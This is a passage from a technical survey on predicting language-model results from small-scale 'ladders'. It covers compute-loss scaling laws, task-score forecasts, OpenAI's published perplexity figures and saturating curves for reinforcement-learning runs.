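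Porian and colleagues attributed the gap to three other choices: leaving the last layer out of the compute count, using too long a warm-up (the initial phase when the learning rate rises), and failing to tune settings separately for each scale. They also questioned whether learning rate decay mattered much, which weakens DeepMind's original explanation. Lourie and colleagues found that a scaling law was recognizable without the decay, but that adding it reduced the squared error on the largest models by 98%. They also found that how parameters were counted made little difference once the settings were well tuned.

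These accounts disagree about how much each cause contributed, but almost all of the proposed errors affect small models more than large ones. An error that shifted every rung equally would have barely changed the recommended proportions. Kaplan and colleagues' data followed straight lines over many orders of magnitude, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the errors.

### Forecasts of large runs

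OpenAI reported the best-known successful forecast in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It fitted a power law with a constant for the irreducible loss to smaller models trained with the same methods and at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used this curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very close to the actual loss. OpenAI published a chart without the underlying numbers, so outsiders can't calculate the error precisely or see how many other curves the company tried.

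The same report contains a forecast of coding ability. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the others by difficulty. The predictions were good except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

In the Hindsight Neglect task, by contrast, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given its odds, after learning how the bet turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did very well. Extrapolating from those earlier models would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, even with a perfect forecast of its loss.

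Academic researchers have since published similar forecasts. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They predicted the loss of two larger runs from experiments that took 300 times less compute. One run had 6.9 billion parameters and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and the other had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, or about 640 per parameter. Developers often train small models for this long because they are cheaper to serve, so a ladder that works only near the optimal ratio would be of limited use to them.

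Delphi provides a stricter test because Marin published its forecast before the result was known. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss of the target run, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The largest run used for the fit took 333 times less compute than the target. Even if all 81 runs in the ladder had been that large, together they would have taken only a quarter of the target's compute.

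The accuracy of a forecast from the same data depends heavily on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts for the seven held-out Delphi runs. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average. A plain fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the 81 small runs was off by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much, although the recipe was identical and the rungs were carefully tuned. A statistical model trained to correct the formula's errors was off by 0.009 nats.

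### Accuracy across many model families

Published forecasts may make the method look more reliable than it is, because a developer whose ladder failed has little reason to write about it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) uses a much broader sample, with losses for 485 models from more than 40 families. It fits over 1,000 scaling laws and predicts the loss of the largest models in each family from the smaller ones.

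The best error they typically obtained was about 4%. They consider this close to the lowest achievable, since the losses of models that differ only in random seed can vary by up to 3.5%. Extrapolating was more accurate than assuming that the target would be no better than the best small model, which gave an average error of 18%.

An error of 4% is large compared with what a developer gains from additional compute. On a loss of 1.97, it is 0.08 nats, and lowering Chinchilla's loss by that much would take about 50 times as much compute, based on Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. But most of the families were not built as ladders, and some had irregular token counts or faulty runs, so a developer who controls the recipe would probably get a smaller error. By the same conversion, Delphi's 0.2% error corresponds to about 15% more compute.

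Choshen and colleagues also compared different ways of choosing the data for the fit:

- Losses from intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, made predictions much more accurate. The exception was the start of training. For the OPT and Pythia families, dropping the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.
- Five models are a safe minimum. With fewer, one odd run can spoil the fit, as Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model did.
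- Rungs closer in size to the target generally help, but several small models can be more useful than one large one. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough for an error below 10%.
- A developer can also train the target itself for about 30% of the planned run and extrapolate from there.

The advice on checkpoints and Hoffmann and colleagues' warning about losses measured partway through a run can both be right, although they seem to conflict. An intermediate loss is somewhat too high when the learning rate has not yet come down, but a single run supplies many such points, and they average out some of the noise. When prediction errors are 4% or more, the noise matters more than the bias. A developer aiming for an error of 0.5%, or trying to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters, has more reason to use complete runs.

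Borrowing constants from another model family sometimes works. Choshen and colleagues took A and α from earlier work and estimated the rest from checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. This predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1%. For OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, the same method gave errors of 15% to 37%, depending on the size of the smaller model used.

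### Fits that agree on the rungs and disagree on the target

Even with good data, many sets of constants can fit a ladder almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much the forecasts from such fits differ. They applied the standard procedure to four real ladders, including Delphi, the Llama 3 ladder and the reconstructed Chinchilla data, then searched for other constants that fitted the rungs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest rung's compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

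Poor optimization explains part of this range. On the four ladders, the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore developed a search that divides the possible constants into regions, calculates the smallest error any point in a region could have, and discards regions that can't contain the best fit. The search guarantees a nearly optimal fit, but on an artificial ladder, two fits within 1% of the optimum still implied compute requirements that differed 75-fold.

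Loss changes very slowly with compute, so forecasts of it can be accurate to a fraction of a percent despite these ratios. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, using 14 times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by 3%, and using 146 times would lower it by 5%. A ladder can therefore predict the loss of a planned run quite well and still be nearly useless for estimating the compute needed to reach a particular loss.

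Much of the difficulty comes from estimating the floor E. Far from the rungs, the other terms become small and the forecast approaches E, but the rungs provide little information about E because their losses are well above it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. The exponent is also uncertain, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* shows that the resulting uncertainty in the forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the rungs. An error of 0.01 in the compute exponent puts the predicted reducible loss off by about 6% after a 300-fold extrapolation and about 10% after a 10,000-fold one.

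The formula itself may also be wrong. It adds the effects of model size and data, which implies that the benefit of more data doesn't depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact in a grid of 404 runs. Their alternative adds one constant, k:

L = E + (A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>)<sup>k</sup>.

If k is 1, this is the usual formula. On their two main datasets, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45. They then fitted both versions to runs that used little compute and predicted 112 of the runs that used the most. The average error was 2.34% for the usual formula and 0.60% for the new one.

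The improvement is smaller elsewhere. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k came out much closer to 1, and the two formulas were about equally accurate. For seven runs far outside one grid in both model size and data, the errors were 2.46% and 2.31%. The new constant also makes E harder to interpret. In one dataset, E fell from 0.45 to 0.03 when k was free to vary, which would implausibly mean that the text is almost perfectly predictable. None of the runs reached a loss close enough to E to determine its value.

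A developer who has already chosen a ratio of tokens to parameters may not need either formula. Videau and colleagues also fitted a separate power law in compute, with its own floor, to the runs at each ratio. The average error was 0.99%. For ratios between 10 and 40 it was 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for the new formula and 3.47% for the usual one. This simple curve, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, doesn't show which ratio is best.

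A developer who does need to compare ratios can use the new formula to build a ladder that takes less compute. The formula needs only small models trained on varying amounts of data and models of varying size trained on little data. These runs took about a tenth of the compute of a full grid, which covers every combination of size and data, in one dataset and a fifth in the other. The new formula's errors stayed between about 0.5% and 1.4% on larger models or datasets left out of the fit, while the usual formula's errors rose to between 3% and 6%.

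### Ladders and the growth of compute

The growth of training compute determines what a ladder costs and how soon it becomes outdated. If the largest runs grow 5 times a year, a top rung with 1% of the target's compute is as large as the frontier was about 2.9 years earlier. For a target of 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, that rung would take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The cost trend described above would put the largest run at $2.9 billion at the end of 2026, so the rung would cost about $29 million. A top rung with 1/10,000 of the target's compute, as for GPT-4, would be as large as the frontier was 5.7 years earlier and cost about $290,000.

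A company has to pay to train new models for the ladder, even at the scale of its old flagship models. In three years it will have changed the data, architecture and training settings, so a curve through the old and new models would mix the effect of scale with that of better recipes.

Delphi's target of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is 50,000 times smaller than a run of 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. For researchers with a fixed budget, this gap grows fivefold each year that the frontier stays on trend. Delphi's accuracy over a factor of 333 in compute is good evidence that a careful ladder works at the scales it covered. Only the companies that train models at the frontier can test whether the same curve continues for almost five more orders of magnitude, and they rarely publish the losses.

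## Predicting task scores rather than loss

A developer who can forecast the loss of a large run still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. Customers and safety teams want to know whether a model can solve mathematics problems or write working code, and developers measure that with scores on test questions. Predicting those scores also requires knowing how they vary with loss, and that relationship has been much less regular than the one between compute and loss.

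### How a smooth loss produces a steep score

Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its score is then p<sup>10</sup>.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Score on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 74% |

On a task that requires ten correct steps, raising the accuracy per step from 0.8 to 0.97 multiplies the score by seven. The loss per step is −ln p, where p is the accuracy per step, so the score equals e<sup>−10 × loss</sup> and rises smoothly but steeply as the loss falls. If every tenfold increase in compute halved the loss per step, starting from an accuracy of 0.5, the loss would follow a perfect power law and the score would go from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. On a test with 100 questions, the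 smallest of these models and a model ten times worse would both most likely get none right. A developer with only those two results would have no trend to extrapolate.

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that later work traced some of these jumps to the choice of metric and to tests with too few samples. In the example above, a grader who gave credit for each correct step would record 50%, 80%, 90% and 97%, with no jump. But changing the metric doesn't remove every jump, and sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because a program with nine correct steps out of ten usually doesn't work.

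### Forecasting a score in two steps

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a ladder of small models to predict the task scores of larger ones rather than their loss. The targets were two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The ladder had four model sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), each trained separately at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. These 16 runs took 5.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a little under 1% of the compute of the two targets combined.

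The tests were eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model reads each question followed by each possible answer in turn, and its choice is the answer with the lowest loss. Bhagia and colleagues call the loss on the correct answer the task loss, and divide it by the answer's length in bytes so that it depends less on the tokenizer.

In step 1, they fit the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for ordinary loss to the task loss of the 16 models. In step 2, they convert task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

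accuracy = a / (1 + e<sup>−k(L − L<sub>0</sub>)</sup>) + b,

where L is the task loss, L<sub>0</sub> is the loss at which the curve is steepest, k determines how steep it is, and a and b set its upper and lower limits. The fit uses about 1,400 intermediate checkpoints, because models of different sizes with the same task loss tend to have about the same accuracy.

For MMLU, the published constants give the 7-billion-parameter model a task loss of

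0.45 + 38.07/N<sup>0.23</sup> + 100.09/D<sup>0.24</sup> = 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.75,

and the MMLU sigmoid turns this into an accuracy of about 52%. The true score was about 49%, and Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast was only 0.6 points off. They published the exponents to two decimals, and that rounding alone can shift the result by a couple of points.

The table shows the errors for all eight tests. The errors of the separate steps are relative, and the final errors are in percentage points.

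| Test | Questions | Step 1 error, 7B | Step 2 error, 7B | Final error, 7B | Final error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 4.3% | 4.7% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 11.7% | 1.0% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.3% | 8.2% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
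| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 13.3% | 4.5% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 7.0% | 7.6% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average final error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Forecasts for four tests were within about 2 points, but those for the two ARC tests of school science questions were off by 8 to 11. On both ARC tests, the forecast of task loss was too high, and the sigmoid gave too low an accuracy even for the true loss, so the errors added up. The formula fitted for ARC-Easy cannot predict a task loss below 0.56 for a model of any size, but the published error implies that the 7-billion-parameter model's actual task loss was about 0.53. On Social IQa, the errors of the two steps partly cancelled, so the final error understates how inaccurate each step was.

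Some of the misses reflect noisy tests. On OpenBookQA, with 500 questions and a score near 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 on MMLU. Bhagia and colleagues suggest measuring how much a test's results fluctuate over the last ten checkpoints of the largest rung, because large fluctuations may mean the forecast will be poor. Across ten tests, they found a correlation of 0.82 between the fluctuation in task loss and the error of step 2. But that correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, which they had left out of the main results because it was noisy and which had by far the largest fluctuation and error. Without it, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.33.

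Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing task loss with ordinary loss on web text. This gave smaller errors on average, about 2.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 for the 13-billion one, mainly because it predicted the ARC scores almost exactly. It did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. They prefer task loss because those two tests have the most questions and are therefore the best evidence. A developer forecasting scores on a new test would have to choose between the two methods before knowing which is more accurate.

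Accuracy also depends on how much more compute the target model uses than the ladder. Cutting the ladder to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. The full ladder still predicted scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa to within 3 points for a 32-billion-parameter model that took over 200 times the ladder's compute.

### Wrong answers and lettered answers

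Schaeffer and colleagues investigated where the predictability goes. They took five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated for each question how closely a model's result tracked its training compute. They did this at every stage of the calculation that leads from loss to accuracy:

1. The starting point is the log probability of the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
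2. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed answers reduced that share to about 40%.
3. Accuracy, which records only whether the correct answer came first, reduced it further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. If a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, it answers correctly. If one wrong answer gets 0.6 instead, the model answers wrongly, although the probability of the correct answer is the same. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging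 over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift between two wrong answers matters only when one of them is nearly as probable as the correct one.

This suggests including the wrong answers in the intermediate loss, which Bhagia and colleagues also tested. The new loss predicted accuracy somewhat better in step 2, with an average error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But its values fall in such a narrow range that small errors in step 1 become large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a model whose loss falls from 0.69 to 0.65 goes from guessing to 83% accuracy. The final forecasts were worse overall, with an average error of over 5 points for both targets. The explanation could still be right, because a loss averaged over all questions doesn't show what happens on each one.

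The format of the questions can also create a jump in scores. Developers often list the options in the prompt and ask for a letter, which is closer to how people use large models. None of the small models in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder scored above chance in this format. The two target models scored at chance early in training, then improved quickly at almost the same point on every test. This happened around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the 13-billion one. Given the batch sizes in the paper, those steps correspond to about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so the two models learned to handle the format after nearly the same amount of compute.

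That is about six times the compute of the ladder's largest run, so no fit to the ladder's runs could have revealed the jump, even though the same runs predicted the MMLU score in the other format to within a point. After the jump, the relationship became regular again. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to checkpoints of the targets and predicted their final lettered MMLU scores to within 0.4 points, but only after a quarter to a half of the full run was complete.

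### How often scores follow a simple trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used with their 104 models. Performance followed a straight line against a suitably transformed loss for 18 tasks (39%). The paper sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks where larger models did worse, where scores rose and then fell, where there was noise around a trend, where there was no trend, and where scores stayed flat and then suddenly improved.

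The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and one definition of success, and it probably understates what a forecaster could achieve. A task with a sudden improvement counts as a failure because the trend isn't linear, but a sigmoid like Bhagia and colleagues' might fit it if some of the small models are already on the rising part of the curve. Gadre and colleagues' largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have been too hard for all of their models. They also got clearer trends by averaging over many tasks, since the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel, but an average is less useful to a developer who needs to know about one ability, such as finding security flaws.

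Lourie, Hu and Cho's evidence on the experimental setup is harder to answer. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama appeared better at a given loss when they measured the loss on C4, and worse when they measured it on computer code. Neither choice of test text is obviously wrong. They also compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre and colleagues' study and a separate project by Magnusson and colleagues. Three of the ten showed different trends:

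- CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in one study and improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson and colleagues' models because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend appeared in the wider range of Gadre and colleagues' models.
- MMLU improved in both, but the curves had different shapes and amounts of noise.

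The reversals on CoQA concern models trained on different data, while a ladder keeps the data fixed. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement in the literature. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly the same loss differed substantially on tasks. In their later paper on small-scale experiments, however, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and equal loss have equal abilities, even if their size, settings, architecture or tokenizer differ. If that holds generally, a developer can predict a task score from the loss within one data mixture but has to measure the relationship again after changing the mixture.

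Even if models with the same loss did equally well on a task, that would not make their scores predictable. Someone who has only seen models with a loss of 2.1 or higher wouldn't know how well a model with a loss of 1.9 would do.

### Measures that register progress in weak models

When small models score near zero, a forecaster can leave them out and fit the curve to larger models, which takes more compute. The forecaster can also use a measure that changes even while the score stays at zero, such as the probability of the correct answer, but the developer wants to know the score itself. Researchers have also tried giving the model more attempts, more material in the prompt, or part of the solution.

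**Repeated attempts.** If a model solves a problem with probability 0.1% per attempt, as the weakest model in the ten-step example does, it has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts is called pass-at-k. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted it with

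−ln(pass-at-k) = E + A/C<sup>α</sup>,

where C is training compute and the constants E, A and α depend on k. The idea of working with the logarithm of the pass rate comes from OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score. They used checkpoints of Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics problems. On the school problems (a test called GSM8K), the floor E disappeared by about 100 attempts, and between one attempt and 10,000 the exponent α rose from about 0.12 to 0.38. More attempts therefore made the measure improve faster with compute and removed the plateau.

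Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues could predict the model trained with the most compute only from checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of its compute. For the pass rate over 10,000 attempts, they needed about a thirtieth. The typical error for one attempt was about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 2%, an error of that size would put the forecast at about 1.4% or 3.0%. They also found a relationship between the pass rate and the probability the model gives to a correct written solution, and its constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute. This is encouraging, but someone forecasting an untrained model doesn't know that probability and has to predict it first, which brings back the two-step problem.

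Model rankings can also change with the number of attempts allowed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields. It compared their ranking by average accuracy with their ranking by pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The rank correlation was 0.62 for five attempts (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), but only 0.05 for 50.

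**Material in the prompt.** A model usually does better when its prompt contains solved examples, and two studies of the same model can disagree because one gave it more of them. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, include this in the formula:

score = (1 − e<sup>−A(C/C₀)<sup>α</sup></sup>) × (1 − e<sup>−B(n/n₀)<sup>β</sup></sup>),

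where C is training compute, n is the length of the prompt and the other letters are fitted constants. A further factor pushes the score towards zero when the prompt exceeds the length the model can handle. Because the terms multiply, a long prompt does little for a model too weak to use it. Fitted to 12 versions of Meta's Llama 2, the formula had average errors of 1.0 points on arithmetic, 3.7 on common-sense questions and 0.7 on translation.

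All 12 versions derive from two base models that differ in compute by a factor of two, so they provide little evidence for the compute term. On five other models, the formula's errors averaged about 4 points for arithmetic and translation and 9 for common sense. Its common-sense prediction for Google's Gemma-2-2B was 26 points too low. The approach is more useful for showing how prompts affect a score than for predicting a much larger run.

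**Partial solutions.** Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier by giving the model varying amounts of help. They show it the beginning of a worked solution, show it a whole solution with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each token it generates. The amount of help is the hint level H, and H = 0 is the original test. On the Delphi ladder, unaided models score close to zero on GSM8K until training compute reaches about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP scores above 7%.

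They then fit a single formula to all models and hint levels:

score = max(F, B + (T − B) × σ(b<sub>1</sub> log<sub>10</sub> C + b<sub>2</sub>H + b<sub>3</sub>)),

where σ is the standard sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), F is the score of a model that is guessing, B and T are the bottom and top of the curve, and b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub> and b<sub>3</sub> are fitted constants. In this formula, a hint has the same effect as a certain increase in compute. The small models show how the score rises with hints, and how that rise shifts with compute. Setting H to zero and C to the target's compute gives the forecast.

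With hints from a stronger model, training runs of at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP were enough to predict the score of Delphi's largest model to within 3 points. That model took a thousand times as much compute and scored 25.9%. A sigmoid fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the fit without hints to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

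The comparison somewhat favours hints, because the main results cover cases in which some models score zero and others don't, and a two-constant curve fitted to a row of zeros is unlikely to predict well. Delphi is also the only real ladder among the five families, and its forecasts depended on averaging over several random seeds. With one seed per compute budget, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, and it assumes that hints substitute for compute at the same rate in small models and in the target. Still, the results are the best evidence so far that models scoring zero can help predict the score of a much larger one.

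Another approach is to predict scores without a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a neural network trained on the histories of earlier models predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for sigmoid-type laws.

### OpenAI's loss figures and new abilities

All these methods need a test that already exists. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for tracking loss itself, because the most important abilities may be ones nobody is testing for. He reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which is their loss after pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that the models did not train on.

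| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The third column is e<sup>−loss</sup>, the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. Small differences in this column compound over many tokens, as they do over the steps of the ten-step task. A drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical passage of 100 tokens e<sup>15</sup>, or about three million, times as probable. A modest change in loss could therefore plausibly separate models that fail at long arguments from models that complete them, but this calculation doesn't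 show at what loss models would begin to succeed.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI did not know beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began producing major results. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said more bluntly that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

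OpenAI might be able to use a ladder to predict how much compute a given recipe needs to reach 0.69, but not for the second step, predicting what a model can do at that level. Bhagia and colleagues could draw their sigmoid because some of their models were already improving on each test, and van Adrichem and colleagues needed worked solutions. For an ability that no model has yet shown, there are no improving scores and no worked solutions. Pachocki is extrapolating from a handful of thresholds that he identified after the fact, and his expectation would be hard to prove wrong because he doesn't specify an ability.

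He lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the floor. Pachocki expects each small gain near it to bring a larger leap in ability.

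Using code as the test text adds to the first problem. Pachocki notes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, because of their training data. He chose this measure because it is the one OpenAI relies on most today.

Other critics have focused on tokenizers. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy try to remove the effect of tokenizers on perplexity. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Because a larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens, an uncorrected switch would make the newer models look worse than they are.

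Microsoft avoided the problem by running its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text with the same tokenizer, which gave 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead, the unit Bhagia and colleagues use for task loss. The companies would still need a common test text.

The omission of post-training is more serious for predicting abilities. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities although they came out almost three years apart. The shift to post-training drove most of OpenAI's progress in between, so a forecaster who relied on perplexity would have missed nearly all of it. The omission also weakens the link between the 0.76 figure and mathematics, because the model that solved the problems presumably also had better post-training than its predecessors. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what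 happened but doubts that it shows the lower perplexity caused the jump, since everything else was improving too. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low perplexity doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate.

There is also some doubt about the curve's shape. It falls steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Microsoft's figure doesn't resolve this, because it comes from a single model and the same text. Measuring a series of OpenAI's models on different text would be a better check, and OpenAI could do it without training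 new models.

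## Predicting the results of reinforcement-learning runs

Forecasts of pretraining loss don't cover reinforcement learning, which now takes a substantial part of the compute behind leading models. Developers therefore also want to predict what a long reinforcement-learning run will achieve. They can't do this with a pretraining ladder, partly because their main measure of reinforcement learning is the share of test problems solved rather than loss. Loss falls slowly over many orders of magnitude of compute, but a success rate can climb most of the way to its ceiling within a single run.

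The training data also differ, because the model generates them and they change as it improves. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, because the usual methods compare better attempts with worse ones. Results therefore depend on how hard the problems are for that model. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (*IsoCompute Playbook*, 2026) found that on easy problems a model can soon stop varying its answers and stop improving. Rewarding variety helped there but made training on hard problems unstable, so they chose different settings for easy and hard problems before measuring how results scale.

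Long runs can also break down. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that training typically became unstable when 10 to 15% of the model's attempts were cut off at the length limit. The researchers' first recipe failed after about 3,500 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), and one modelled on DeepSeek's failed after about 6,000. A curve fitted to the earlier scores would not have predicted either failure, although a rising share of cut-off attempts gives some warning.

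### A saturating curve for a single run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including one run of 100,000, to look for recipes whose results a developer can predict. They describe a run by an S-shaped curve:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>),

where R is the success rate after C GPU-hours and R<sub>0</sub> is the rate at the start. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the run:

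- A is the ceiling, the success rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C<sub>mid</sub> is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness. If B is 1.7, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 13 times as much compute. If B is 1.1, it takes more than 50 times as much.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30, with a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2. It would reach 0.45 after 2,500 GPU-hours, 0.54 after 5,000, 0.58 after 10,000 and 0.595 after 20,000.

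Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. They excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit because the success rate rises almost linearly during roughly the first pass through the training problems and follows the curve only afterwards. When they repeated one run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

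The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters. The S-shaped curve fitted to its first 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling on the success rate at 0.645, and the actual success rate followed the curve closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the data from the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645.

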